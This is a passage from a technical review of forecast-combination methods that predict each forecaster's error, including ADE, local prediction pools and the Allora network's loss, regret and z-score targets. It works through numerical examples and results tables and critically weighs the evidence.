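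If the predicted errors are 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, the leads are 1.0, 0.5 and 0, and the weights are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. If the predicted errors are 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, the leads are 0.02, 0.01 and 0, and the weights are the same. The weights depend only on the ratios between the leads, so they are spread just as widely when the error models predict nearly equal errors for all the forecasters.

In the second case the three forecasters are almost equally good. If their errors are uncorrelated, equal weights are close to optimal, and the rescaled weights give a mean squared error 67% higher than equal weights do. With two forecasters the formula always gives one of them all the weight, so for A and B it simply selects the better one.

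The damage is much smaller in a pool of the size ADE was built for. If 25 equally accurate forecasters have evenly spaced predicted errors, their weights range from 8% to zero. The mean squared error is then 36% higher than with equal weights if the forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, but only 0.2% higher if every pair has a correlation of 0.9, because the choice of weights matters little when forecasters make nearly the same errors.

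The last step reduces the weight of forecasters that resemble better ones. ADE ranks the forecasters by weight and compares each one, $i$, with every forecaster $j$ ranked above it. It computes the correlation $c_{ij}$ between their forecasts over roughly the last 50 steps and moves the amount

$$c_{ij}\,w_i\,w_j$$

from $i$ to $j$. With weights of 0.67 and 0.33 and a correlation of 0.9, the amount is 0.2, and the weights become 0.87 and 0.13. According to Cerqueira and colleagues, a forecaster that correlates perfectly with those above it loses all its weight, but in this example their formula would still leave it 0.11.

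The penalty uses the correlation between forecasts, but the benefit of averaging depends on the correlation between errors. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If one forecaster is always too high and another always too low, their forecasts can be strongly correlated even though their errors cancel. The penalty then wrongly reduces the weight of one of them.

### Results on 62 series

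The test series had between 949 and 3,000 observations, recorded at intervals from five minutes to a day. They included water consumption in Porto, solar radiation, electricity demand, river flows and share prices. Some were closely related, since 13 came from a single set of Italian air-quality measurements and 10 were the share prices of aerospace companies.

The 50 forecasters came from 13 families of methods, including neural networks, random forests, Gaussian processes and ARIMA, a standard statistical model for time series. For each series, Cerqueira and colleagues picked 15 overlapping periods at random. In each period, they trained every model on half of the series and forecast the next quarter one step at a time. They did not retrain any model during the test.

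To count wins and losses, they divided each method's root mean squared error by that of equal weights. They called it a draw if two methods differed by less than 0.01 on this scale, which is too small a difference to matter in practice. For example, if equal weights have an error of 100, ADE draws with a rival if their errors are 95.0 and 95.8, and wins if they are 95.0 and 96.5. A statistical test gave the probability of each result, and the numbers in parentheses are how many series had a probability above 95%.

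| Method compared with ADE | ADE wins | Draws | ADE losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original arbitrating | 59 (41) | 2 (0) | 1 (0) |
| Best forecaster on the training data | 53 (42) | 6 (0) | 3 (0) |
| EWA | 39 (9) | 23 (8) | 0 (0) |
| ARIMA alone | 37 (33) | 17 (7) | 8 (5) |
| Equal weights | 35 (24) | 24 (17) | 3 (1) |
| Stacking | 34 (13) | 16 (2) | 12 (3) |
| Recent-error weights, last 50 steps | 24 (19) | 35 (26) | 3 (2) |
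| MLpol | 14 (2) | 43 (26) | 5 (2) |
| Plain average of the recently best half | 13 (10) | 45 (32) | 4 (1) |

ADE had the best average rank and seldom lost to any of these methods. Stacking, which trains a model to produce the combined forecast from the individual forecasts, beat it most often. But ADE's lead over the best past-error methods was small. It beat MLpol, which only keeps a running total of regrets, on 14 series, only two of them with a probability above 95%.

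The last row comes closest to isolating the effect of the predicted errors. That method removes the same half of the forecasters as ADE and gives the rest equal weights, so ADE differs from it only in using predicted errors and a correlation penalty. The two methods drew on 45 of the 62 series, and on 32 of these the probability of a draw was above 95%. Some of ADE's 13 wins may come from the penalty, since the full method beat a version without it on eight series.

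ADE beat equal weights on 35 series, but on only 13 when the equal-weight average left out the same forecasters as ADE. Most of the improvement over equal weights therefore seems to come from dropping forecasters that have recently done badly.

### Variants of ADE

Cerqueira and colleagues also tested ADE with one part removed or replaced. The table again counts the series on which the full method did better or worse than each variant.

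| Variant | Full ADE wins | Draws | Full ADE losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the forecaster with the lowest predicted error | 50 (24) | 11 (2) | 1 (1) |
| Keep all 50 forecasters | 25 (16) | 34 (22) | 3 (1) |
| No correlation penalty | 8 (6) | 53 (47) | 1 (0) |
| The 2017 version | 15 (9) | 46 (31) | 1 (1) |
| Add each forecaster's predicted error to its forecast, then average | 55 (34) | 2 (0) | 5 (1) |

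Using only the forecaster predicted to be best was much worse than averaging. The error models are too imprecise to reliably identify the best of dozens of similar forecasters, and even picking the right one loses the benefit of averaging.

Keeping all 50 forecasters was also worse on 25 series. If the random forests had predicted errors very accurately, the poor forecasters would have received little weight, and removing them beforehand would have made less difference. The rescaling adds to the problem by giving some weight to every forecaster except the worst.

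The last variant uses the error models to correct the forecasts instead of weighting them. This requires predicting the signed error, which also failed in Kim and colleagues' tests. Cerqueira and colleagues define the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a correction should subtract the predicted error, but they write that they added it. If their code does the same, the wrong sign alone could explain the variant's poor result.

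The 2017 version has no correlation penalty and computes the weights with the softmax, an exponential function, instead of linear rescaling. The two versions tied on most series.

The settings mattered less than these design choices. On the 33 series with 3,000 observations, Cerqueira and colleagues tried 117 combinations of the share of forecasters kept and the length of the window used to judge them. Keeping around half worked best, and the window length made little difference unless it was extremely short. In another experiment, they drew ensembles of 5 to 100 forecasters at random from a pool of 100. Larger ensembles were more accurate, but the gains became negligible above 50 forecasters.

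The correlation penalty did not transfer well to other methods. With the penalty, weights based on recent errors improved on 27 series and got worse on 4. But MLpol got worse on 27 series and improved on 8, and EWA got worse on 33 and improved on 4. Cerqueira and colleagues left explaining this for future work.

### Cost and retraining

On every series, ADE took longer than a plain average of the half of the forecasters that had recently done best, mostly because it had to train and run the error models. Each forecaster must also be trained ten times, nine times to get out-of-sample errors and once for the final version. This repeated training takes little compute for 50 small models on a few thousand observations, but it can use more compute than any other step when the forecasters are large neural networks.

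Cerqueira and colleagues suggested replacing the separate error models with one model that predicts all the errors, though they expected such a model to become cumbersome for large ensembles. *Streaming Time Series Forecasting using Multi-Target Regression with Dynamic Ensemble Selection* (Boulegane, Bifet and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach for data that arrive continuously. *Arbitrated Dynamic Ensemble with Abstaining for Time-Series Forecasting on Data Streams* presents another method for such data, which allows forecasters to abstain.

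Retraining adds to the cost but improves accuracy. On the 33 longest series, Cerqueira and colleagues trained on the first 70% of each series, tested on the rest and compared five policies. From best to worst average rank, these were:

1. retraining both the forecasters and the error models every 100 steps
2. retraining only the forecasters
3. retraining only the error models
4. retraining nothing, as in the main test
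5. training the error models only on errors from the test period, as in the original arbitrating method

The second and third policies performed almost equally. The fifth came last, so getting errors from the training data is worth the extra rounds of training.

### Drift

Error models work best when old conditions return, as with seasons or repeated spells of turbulence. If a series moves into entirely new conditions, both the forecasters and their error models become outdated. A random forest predicts averages of past errors, so it can never predict an error larger than the largest in its training data. Cerqueira and colleagues suggested, but did not test, monitoring the combined forecast's loss and retraining forecasters or adding new ones when the loss rises too far.

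In *Drift-Adjusted And Arbitrated Ensemble Framework For Time Series Forecasting*, Chatterjee, Paul and colleagues (2020) tried to make old data useful after a gradual change. They cut the series into slices of equal length and compared the mean of each old slice with that of the latest one. If a paired t-test gave a p-value below 0.5, they multiplied the observations in the old slice by positive weights that averaged one, chosen to bring its mean as close as possible to the latest mean. Even in a stable series, about half of the p-values fall below 0.5, so the method adjusts about half of the old slices.

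They then trained each forecaster on the slices and measured its one-step-ahead percentage error. For each forecaster, they fitted a regression tree to predict that error from the quantiles of the slice. They applied a softmax to the predicted errors to get the ensemble weights.

The test used three forecasters and two series, one of daily orders at a shop and one artificial. The adjustment improved the ensemble substantially on the orders but only marginally on the artificial series. Chatterjee and colleagues showed these results only as charts, and attributed the difference to the larger jumps in the artificial series. Matching a distant mean requires some very large weights, which makes the match unreliable unless the slices are long. If the new mean lies above every value in the old slice, no such weights can produce it. The adjustment corrects only the mean, so it does not account for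 a change in volatility like the one that separates A from B.

### Software

Cerqueira's *tsensembler* (2020) is an R package that contains ADE, several past-error methods, and functions for updating the weights and the forecasters. Its version is 0.1.0, and its documentation dates from October 2020.

metaforecast's *Dynamic Ensembles* describes a Python package that also includes ADE, but its default settings differ from the method tested on the 62 series. The error models use LightGBM, a library for boosted decision trees, instead of random forests, and their features are lagged values that the user lists. The package wraps the error models in a single object, which still fits a separate model for each forecaster.

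The package also keeps all the forecasters unless the user sets a lower share. Users should probably do so, since keeping all of them was worse on 25 of the 62 series. The package then chooses forecasters by their accuracy on validation data rather than over the last 50 steps, and the documentation lists the function that would update this choice as "not implemented yet". In the documentation's example, the error model learns from errors one month ahead and sets weights for forecasts up to twelve months ahead, whereas the original experiments tested only forecasts one step ahead.

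### Local prediction pools

Some forecasters give a probability distribution for the outcome instead of a single number. The usual measure of such a forecast is the log score, $\log p_i(y)$, where $p_i$ is the forecaster's probability density and $y$ is the outcome. The score is higher when the forecaster considered the outcome more likely, so the loss is its negative. The combined forecast is a weighted average of the densities, known as a linear pool.

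Oelrich, Villani and Ankargren (2021), in *Local prediction pools*, let the weights depend on conditions. The user chooses variables $z$ that might affect the forecasters' accuracy, whether or not the forecasters themselves use them. Their caliper method then estimates each forecaster's expected log score at the current $z$ by averaging its past scores in similar conditions, meaning those within a distance $\rho$ of $z$. If there are $n$ such past cases and forecaster $i$ has the average score $\bar s_i$ in them, its weight is

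$$w_i=\frac{e^{n\bar s_i}}{\sum_j e^{n\bar s_j}}.$$

Suppose two forecasters have average scores of −1.0 and −1.2. With five similar cases, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. With 50, the first forecaster's weight is more than 0.999. With no similar cases, the weights are equal. Unlike ADE's rescaling, this formula depends on both the size of the gap between scores and the amount of evidence for it.

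A larger distance $\rho$ brings in less similar cases and also sharpens the weights, because $n$ grows. If two forecasters are equally good overall and the distance covers the whole record, their total scores diverge by chance, and one eventually gets nearly all the weight. To separate the two effects, Oelrich and colleagues also proposed replacing $n$ with a constant that the user can tune.

In the applications, they chose $\rho$ at each step based on its past performance. In the first, they forecast US interest rates, GDP growth and inflation one quarter ahead from 2010 to early 2019. Three of the four forecasters were vector autoregressions, which predict several series from one another's past values, and the fourth was based on regression trees. The conditions were GDP growth, inflation, the federal funds rate and the Purchasing Managers' Index. In the second, they forecast daily bicycle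 rentals in Washington DC over 330 days with three forecasters, using temperature, humidity, wind speed and an indicator for Thanksgiving and Christmas.

The table gives total log scores, so higher is better. Fixed optimised weights maximise the pool's past score and are the same in all conditions. Local optimised weights maximise the pool's score on similar past cases only, so they are learned without a separate prediction for each forecaster.

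| Target | Equal weights | Fixed optimised weights | Local optimised weights | Caliper method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal funds rate | 34.4 | 51.9 | 51.7 | 52.8 |
| GDP growth | −31.4 | −28.9 | −27.6 | −28.2 |
| Inflation | −20.4 | −23.3 | −19.5 | −16.1 |
| Bicycle rentals | 93.2 | 123.1 | 137.8 | 125.8 |

The caliper method beat equal weights on all four targets, but fixed optimised weights achieved most of that gain on three of them. On inflation, the fixed weights did worse than equal weights. They relied almost entirely on one autoregression, the forecaster with the best overall record, while the caliper method gave more weight to the regression trees in conditions that suited them. Its advantage over equal weights was 4.3 points over 37 quarters, so it assigned about 12% more probability density to the actual outcome in a typical quarter.

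Similar cases become rare as the number of variables grows. With about 150 past forecasts in the economic application, Oelrich and colleagues used only four of the eight available variables.

*Modeling local predictive ability with power-transformed Gaussian process regression* (Oelrich and Villani, 2024) replaces the average of nearby scores with a Gaussian process, a flexible regression that also measures the uncertainty of its estimates. Log scores are hard to model because their distribution is very skewed. When the forecasts and the data are both normally distributed, subtracting each score from its highest possible value and taking the cube root makes the result roughly normal. The transformation also makes the calculation much faster. Without it, the method was too slow beyond a few hundred observations.

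The model's estimates for Christmas Day 2012 show how conditions affect its predictions. For an ordinary day with the same weather, it predicted that the regression trees would do about as well as a Bayesian linear regression, and that a third forecaster with changing volatility would do worst. For Christmas, it predicted that the third forecaster would do well and the trees would do worst by a wide margin. The data contained only five earlier holidays of this kind.

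For all three forecasters, the Gaussian process predicted the next log score better than a running average did when judged by the median day. It did worse on the mean because of a few days when its predictions were extremely bad.

To turn the estimates into weights, Oelrich and Villani computed the probability that each forecaster has the highest expected score. Using these probabilities directly as weights gave a total log score of 107.1 on the bicycle data, compared with 98.7 for equal weights. Also adjusting how strongly the weights favour the likely best forecaster raised the score to 136.4, slightly above the caliper method's 133.7 but well below the 145.3 of local optimised weights.

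Separate models give misleading probabilities that one forecaster is better than another, because they ignore that forecasters tend to do well and badly together. Suppose one forecaster's expected score is 0.5 higher than another's and each estimate has a variance of 1. If the estimates are independent, the first forecaster has a 64% chance of being better. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them is much less uncertain, and the chance is 87%.

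Oelrich and Villani therefore also fitted one joint model to all three forecasters. This raised the score of the unadjusted weights from 107.1 to 115.9. With the adjustment, the separate models scored slightly higher, 136.4 against 131.7, almost entirely because of a few days at the end of the data. The joint model also took much more computation to run.

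## Choosing what to predict: loss, regret or standing among the forecasters

ADE's error models predict each forecaster's absolute error, but its weights depend only on how those predictions compare with one another. An error model could instead predict how a forecaster's error compares with the others'. With linear regressions on the same variables, this would make no difference. But boosted trees and random forests choose their splits to suit the target, so changing the target can change which forecaster is predicted to do best.

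In *Context-Aware Inference via Performance Forecasting in Decentralized Learning Networks*, Pfeffer, Kruijssen and colleagues (2025) compared a forecaster's loss, regret and regret z-score as prediction targets. They built their error models for the Allora network, a blockchain system that rewards participants for supplying forecasts, and several of their choices follow from its design.

### How the Allora network combines forecasts

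*Allora* (Kruijssen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024) describes a network divided into topics, each with one quantity to forecast and one loss function. Participants called workers submit forecasts of that quantity, predictions of other workers' losses, or both. Once the outcome is known, other participants, called reputers, report the losses, and the network averages their reports, weighting each by the tokens the reputer has staked. Workers earn rewards according to how much they improve the combined forecast, which the network estimates by recomputing the forecast without each worker's contribution.

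A worker that forecasts the quantity is a forecaster, and one that predicts the forecasters' losses runs an error model. At each step, the network converts each error model's predictions into weights and uses them to combine the individual forecasts into one. It then averages these combined forecasts with the individual ones, using weights based on a moving average of past regrets in which the latest step counts for 10%. Without the error models, the network weights the forecasters only by their past errors. Pfeffer and colleagues call this the "naive" network inference and use it as the baseline in all their tests.

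An error model has to learn from the forecasts that participants submitted. Their models and data are private, so nobody else can retrain the forecasters on old data, as ADE does, to see how they would have performed. The submitted forecasts are all out-of-sample, but a new forecaster starts with no record.

### Formulas for the three targets

Let $\ell_{i,t}$ be the loss of forecaster $i$ at time $t$, and $\ell^{c}_{t}$ the loss of the combined forecast. Pfeffer and colleagues work with logarithms, so in their paper "log loss" simply means the logarithm of the loss, and lower is better. The three targets are

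$$\log \ell_{i,t+1},\qquad R_{i,t+1}=\log \ell^{c}_{t+1}-\log \ell_{i,t+1},\qquad Z_{i,t+1}=\frac{R_{i,t+1}-\bar R_{t+1}}{s_{t+1}},$$

where $\bar R$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the regrets across forecasters at that step. The combined loss is the same for every forecaster, so it cancels from $Z$. The z-score therefore measures a forecaster's log loss against the other forecasters' log losses, with the sign reversed so that higher is better.

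A forecaster's log loss reflects both how hard the step was for everyone and how well the forecaster did given that difficulty. Only the second part matters for the weights, but a model trained on losses has to predict both. Regret removes most of the common part by subtracting the combined forecast's loss, and the z-score removes it by subtracting the forecasters' average loss. The unpredictable part of the outcome cancels in the same way in Zhu and Timmermann's loss differences.

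Regret also has a weakness, because it depends on the weights the network already uses. Suppose one forecaster has a loss of 1 and the combined forecast has a loss of 2, so the forecaster's regret is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If the network then learns to follow that forecaster, the combined loss falls towards 1 and the regret falls towards 0, although the forecaster is as good as before. In *Thorough testing of new forecaster model*, a researcher posting as joel on the network's forum saw this in a simulation and proposed the z-score for that reason.

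Taking logarithms also changes which forecasters look best. Suppose one forecaster's squared error is always 1, and another's is 0.01 nine times out of ten and 100 the tenth time. The second has a mean squared error ten times as large but a lower average log loss (−3.7 against 0). The logarithm does no harm if all the forecasters' errors have distributions of the same shape, but forecasters that make rare large mistakes will score too well on all three targets.

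### From each target to weights

To use predicted losses, the network has to convert them into regrets. It does not yet know the combined loss at time $t+1$, so it substitutes the latest one it has:

$$\hat R_{i,t+1}=\log \ell^{c}_{t}-\log\hat\ell_{i,t+1}.$$

It divides the predicted regrets by their standard deviation across forecasters to get $x_i$, and passes the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

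$$w_i\propto\frac{1}{1+e^{-p(x_i-c)}},\qquad p=3,\quad c=0.75.$$

The function is flat well above 0.75, so all forecasters there get about the same weight, and the weight shrinks exponentially well below 0.75. For the z-score target, $x_i$ is the predicted z-score minus 1. Pfeffer and colleagues subtracted the 1 because doing so improved performance.

Suppose three forecasters have losses of 1, 2 and 4, the previous combined loss is 2, and the error model predicts perfectly. The regrets are 0.69, 0 and −0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.57, so $x$ is 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The sigmoid gives 0.806, 0.095 and 0.003, and the weights are 0.89, 0.11 and 0.00.

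Now suppose the next step is ten times easier or ten times harder for every forecaster. In the table, we assume that the combined loss changes in the same proportion but the network still has the old value of 2.

| Losses at the next step | Weights from predicted losses | Weights from predicted regrets | Weights from predicted z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.89, 0.11, 0.00 | 0.89, 0.11, 0.00 | 0.97, 0.03, 0.00 |
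| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.89, 0.11, 0.00 | 0.97, 0.03, 0.00 |
| 10, 20, 40 | 0.97, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.89, 0.11, 0.00 | 0.97, 0.03, 0.00 |

In the easy step, every forecaster seems to beat the outdated combined loss by a wide margin. All three fall on the flat part of the sigmoid, so even perfect predictions produce equal weights. Even halving the losses shifts the weights to 0.52, 0.43 and 0.05.

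This problem is worse when the error model has little useful information, because it then predicts similar losses for every forecaster and the standard deviation in the denominator is small. If the predicted log losses have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the combined log loss jumps by 0.5 in one step, every $x_i$ moves by 2.5, enough to push most forecasters onto or off the flat part. The weights then depend more on chance variation in the last combined forecast's loss than on the predictions.

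A simple remedy is to subtract the average of the predicted log losses instead of the previous combined loss. Pfeffer and colleagues remark that centring losses on their mean would amount to the z-score target, but they report no test in which the error model predicts losses and the network centres them afterwards. Their comparison therefore does not separate the difficulty of learning losses from any harm done by this conversion.

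### Features, and one shared model or many

Pfeffer and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees, from the libraries LightGBM and XGBoost. ADE's error models see only the recent values of the series, but these also see the forecasters' own records. The features fall into three groups:

- each forecaster's current forecast and its latest loss, regret, reward and score, along with the latest combined loss
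- transformations of the forecasts, losses and regrets, such as rates of change, moving averages and moving standard deviations, usually over spans of 3 and 14 steps
- outside data on the subject, which for a price topic means opening, high, low and closing prices, trading volume, and indicators computed from them

They also looked for periodic patterns. If a series correlated with its own value at some lag, at 99% significance on two different measures, the model got that lagged value as a feature. They then dropped one of every pair of features with a correlation above 0.95, which usually reduced the initial 80 features to about 50. By default, the models trained on the latest 1,000 steps.

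The remaining choice is whether to train one error model for the whole pool, with the forecaster's identity as a feature, or a separate error model for each forecaster. A shared model has many times more examples and can apply what it learns from one forecaster to similar ones. But it may give the identity feature no weight and predict the pool's average performance for every forecaster. Separate models keep forecasters distinct, but each has less data, and there is none for a new forecaster.

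The network's first error model, described in *Standard forecaster model*, was shared and predicted losses. Its developers reported typical errors of 3% to 7% for the best versions. These figures are probably too optimistic, because the developers tested the model by holding out one recent record at a time and training on the rest. The remaining records would include other forecasters' losses at the same moment, which reveal how hard that step was.

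The current default is a mixture: separate models for forecasters with enough history, and a shared model for the others.

### Simulated forecasters

Pfeffer and colleagues began with simulated regrets. Two forecasters had regrets that rose and fell in regular waves, with heights of 1 and 1.5 and periods of 10 and 17 steps, plus random noise between −1 and 1. Eight others had only the noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.58, so no model could have a root mean squared error much below that.

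Separate models came close, with errors of 0.659 and 0.655 for the two wave-like forecasters. The shared model had errors of 0.709 and 0.669 and partly confused the two. Over all ten forecasters, the separate and shared models were nearly equal, at 0.621 and 0.628, because the shared model was better at predicting a flat average for the eight random ones. (Pfeffer and colleagues give the same pair of figures, 0.709 and 0.669, for separate models without the periodic lags, so one of the two comparisons may contain a copying error.)

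Another forecaster did better by 1 on every tenth step and was otherwise random. With the periodic lags as features, the error was 0.333. Without them it was 0.474, worse than the roughly 0.42 that a constant prediction would give. Moving averages of recent regrets cannot anticipate an isolated good step, and here they made the model's predictions worse.

A more realistic simulation used an artificial price that drifted up, drifted down or had no drift, in spells of about five steps each. Of the ten forecasters, one was accurate when the price drifted up, one when it drifted down and one when there was no drift. Four predicted at random, and three followed moving averages and so reacted late to every drift. The error models trained on 1,000 steps, and the test covered the next 100.

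In one run, the mean logarithm of the loss was 0.57 for weights from predicted z-scores and 1.09 for weights from past errors. The typical loss was therefore about 40% lower with predicted z-scores if the logarithms are natural, or about 70% lower if they are base 10. Most of the gain came during the drifts, when the past-error weights adjusted too late.

The simulation suits performance forecasting very well. The drifts last about five steps, while the baseline's moving average has a half-life of between six and seven steps, so weights based on past errors could hardly have kept up. The simulation also makes the forecasters' skills depend on the drift, which recent price changes reveal. The test shows that the error models can find such a relationship when one exists.

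To compare the targets, Pfeffer and colleagues repeated the simulation 100 times for each combination of target, model structure and set of averaging spans, with 200 test steps. Z-scores did best for all nine sets of spans, followed by regrets and then losses. The best setting, a separate z-score model with a span of 3 steps, had a median log loss of 1.547. Separate models that predicted losses often failed to beat weights based on past errors.

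The shared model consistently did better than separate models only when the target was the loss. This is probably because losses include the difficulty of each step, which is common to all forecasters. Separate models each estimate that difficulty with a different error, which distorts the comparison between forecasters. A shared model tends to make the same error for every forecaster, so the error cancels when they are compared.

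Pfeffer and colleagues also report how closely each model predicted its own target in a single run. The root mean squared errors were 1.14 for log loss, 1.43 for regret and 0.84 for z-score. These errors are not comparable because the targets vary by different amounts. Z-scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at every step by definition, so a model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1, and 0.84 is a modest improvement on that. The targets can be compared fairly only by the loss of the combined forecasts they produce.

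### Live Ethereum prices

For the live test, Pfeffer and colleagues used data from the network's trial version, where six forecasters predicted the US dollar price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum five minutes ahead. The data run from 2 to 23 June 2025, and each test covered 500 steps. The team again repeated every setting 100 times and took the median log loss of the combined forecast.

| Target | Best median with 1,000 training steps | Best median with any training length | Best training length |
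|---|---|---|---|
| Regret z-score | 1.782 | 1.773 | 3,000 steps |
| Regret | 1.779 | 1.779 | 1,000 steps |
| Loss | 1.797 | 1.791 | 3,000 steps |

With 1,000 training steps, all the z-score models beat past-error weights at the median. Regret models did so consistently only when each forecaster had its own model. Loss models did not do so consistently, whether or not each forecaster had its own, but separate loss models did with 3,000 or 5,000 training steps.

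More data made the separate regret models worse. Pfeffer and colleagues suspect this is because slow changes in the combined loss shift every forecaster's regret and make old examples misleading. Spikes in the combined loss caused a similar problem over short periods. The lowest regrets often came from a bad combined forecast rather than a bad forecaster, and the models could not predict them.

The differences between targets are small. The gap of 0.018 between z-score and loss means a typical loss 2% lower with natural logarithms or 4% lower with base 10. The standard error that Pfeffer and colleagues give for the medians, about 0.001, is far smaller than the gap, but it measures only the randomness of tuning the models, not how results would vary from week to week. Five hundred steps of five minutes cover less than two days of trading, and the best medians come from comparing many settings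 on the test data itself.

Poor performance was easier to predict than good performance with every target, as one would expect from taking the logarithm of the loss. If a forecaster's errors are normally distributed and its skill never changes, the smallest tenth of its squared errors are at least 29 times smaller than the median, while the largest tenth are at least 6 times larger. A very low log loss is therefore mostly luck, which no feature can predict, while a high one more often has a cause, such as the forecaster reacting slowly to a price move.

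One of the six forecasters was also worse than the others most of the time. *Allora Network Performance Report* (Kruijssen, 2025) shows a similar case on a live topic, where an error model correctly predicted high losses for one poor forecaster and the network gave it almost no weight. Weighting by past errors can also find a forecaster like this. The evidence specific to performance forecasting is that predictions also rose and fell with each forecaster's own losses. In the Ethereum test, this relationship was weak, though statistically significant for most forecasters.

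The company's other tests agree on the order of the targets but report larger gains. Pfeffer (2025), in *How Forecasters In Allora Make AI Context-Aware and Smarter*, gives these log losses for two stretches of five-minute price forecasts, using z-scores as the target:

| Price | Predicted z-scores | Past-error weights | Best single forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 0.93 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
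| Bitcoin | 4.06 | 4.35 | 4.23 |

He chose them as illustrations, so they are weaker evidence than the repeated tests. In joel's forum tests on the same two currencies, separate loss models did worse than the best single forecaster on both and worse than past-error weights on Ethereum.

None of these tests includes equal weights or learned weights. With one persistently poor forecaster in a pool of six, the obvious baseline is a plain average of the other five. ADE tied with a baseline of that kind on most of its series, so the gain could easily have disappeared in such a comparison. The past-error baseline may also have been weaker than necessary, because it used fixed settings for its moving average and sigmoid while the error models were tuned extensively. Kruijssen, Valieva and Longmore (2025) had found, in *Optimizing Decentralized Online Learning for Supervised Regression and Classification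 Problems*, that the best values of both settings depend on the number of participants and the type of problem.

Another weakness is that the evidence is not independent. Pfeffer and his co-authors work for the Allora Foundation, and their paper appeared in the journal *Allora Decentralized Intelligence*. According to Allora Labs' press release *New research proves mutant AI swarms outperform optimized models in a changing world* (2026), Diederik Kruijssen, the company's chief scientist and a co-author of the paper, founded and heads the journal. No independent group seems to have repeated the comparison of the three targets. Kruijssen's later paper, *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026), leaves out performance forecasting and sets weights from past regrets, but only to simplify a study of a different question, so it is not evidence against the method.

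### When the pool of forecasters changes

Forecasters join and leave both the Allora network and surveys of experts. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) found that methods using only historical information performed relatively poorly on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and suggested that past performance is a less reliable guide there because the pool changes.

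When the pool of forecasters changes, a forecaster's loss stays the same because it depends only on its own forecast. Its regret shifts whenever the combined forecast gets better or worse, so if several good forecasters join, everyone else's regret falls although their accuracy is the same. The z-score depends directly on the other members of the pool. In the example with losses of 1, 2 and 4, the middle forecaster's z-score drops from 0 to −0.45 if a forecaster with a loss of 0.5 joins.

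Adding a very bad fourth forecaster, with a loss of 100, to the same three causes more trouble. It gets almost no weight, but it inflates the standard deviation, which pushes the other z-scores closer together. The weights on the original three change from 0.97, 0.03 and 0.00 to 0.70, 0.23 and 0.07. Predicted losses and regrets have the same problem, because the network divides them by a standard deviation too. Dropping very bad forecasters before computing the z-scores would prevent this.

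Another option is to measure every forecaster against a fixed reference. *TimeRSI* (2026), a system for choosing among forecasting models, divides each candidate's error by the error of one reference model in the same period. To predict this ratio, it looks up past periods that resemble the present one on six features, such as the recent trend and the shape of the reference forecast. Because the reference stays the same, the target does not change when other forecasters join or leave or when the weights change. However, when the reference's error happens to be close to zero, every ratio for that period becomes very large. *TimeRSI* stops the denominator from reaching zero, but a few such periods could still dominate an average of ratios. Taking the logarithm would reduce their influence and turn the ratio into a regret relative to the reference.

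### Predicting ranks

An error model can also predict a forecaster's rank. Ranks always run from 1 to $N$, so one forecaster's very large error cannot distort the others' values, and neither can a step that is hard for everyone.

Ranks discard the size of the gaps between forecasters' losses. Losses of 1, 2 and 4 have the same ranks as losses of 1, 1.01 and 100. A common rule makes each weight proportional to one divided by the rank, which gives weights of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18 in both cases. In the second case, the last forecaster gets 18% of the weight even though its loss is 100 times that of the best. Z-scores distinguish the two cases and give weights of about 0.50, 0.50 and 0.00 in the second.

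Predicting an average rank recovers some of this information. A forecaster's expected rank is 1 plus the sum, over its rivals, of the probability that the rival beats it. With only two forecasters, nearly equal ones will therefore both have a predicted rank near 1.5. In that case, predicting rank is equivalent to predicting the probability of winning, which Granziera and Sekhposyan used as a weight, and it likewise fails to account for rare, large losses.

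Vaiciukynas, Kontrimas and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Step Meta-Learning for Time-Series Forecasting Ensemble*, chose which forecasting methods to combine by predicting their ranks. For each of 12,561 microeconomic series from the M4 competition, they ranked 22 methods on six error measures and averaged the six rankings. They then trained one random forest for all the methods to predict a method's rank from its name and 390 features of the series, using a training criterion that made the forest most precise near the top of the ranking. A second forest predicted how many of the top methods to combine.

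Weights of one divided by the rank gave the best results, with an average percentage error of 9.21%, against 11.05% for Theta, a standard statistical method. This shows that ranks can work, but the published comparison is only with Theta and another competition benchmark, so it is unclear whether predicting errors with the same forest would have done better or worse.

In *Recommender Systems Algorithm Selection for Ranking Prediction on Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2024), Wegmeth, Vente and Beel compared predicting scores with predicting ranks, though for recommender systems rather than forecasts. Using 72 datasets, they trained a separate model for each algorithm to predict either its score on a new dataset or its rank among the algorithms. They measured how well the predicted order matched the true one with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.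 Predicting ranks rather than scores raised the median correlation by 0.124 on average. This correlation depends only on order, so it favours models trained on ranks, and a better order does not guarantee better weights.

*Multi-Objective Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2022) compared several ways of predicting which model configurations would do best on a dataset. A model trained to rank the configurations, with extra emphasis on the top places, was much better at identifying the best ones than the alternatives. *FFORMPP* (2019) instead uses a single model to predict the errors of all the forecasters at once, then ranks the forecasters by those predictions. This preserves the size of the gaps between forecasters and lets the model use the correlation between their errors.

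A forecaster's error can also be ranked against its own past errors. Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, predict the percentile of a forecaster's next error among all the errors it has made on the same series. They chose percentiles because raw errors depend on the scale and difficulty of each series, which makes them a poor target for a model that learns from many series. On data of the same kind as the training data, predicted and actual percentiles had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 to 0.90.

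That result is strong, but Inácio and colleagues use it to decide when to withhold a forecast, and it does not carry over to setting weights. If every forecaster is about to make one of its largest errors, all the percentiles are high and give no reason to prefer one forecaster to another.

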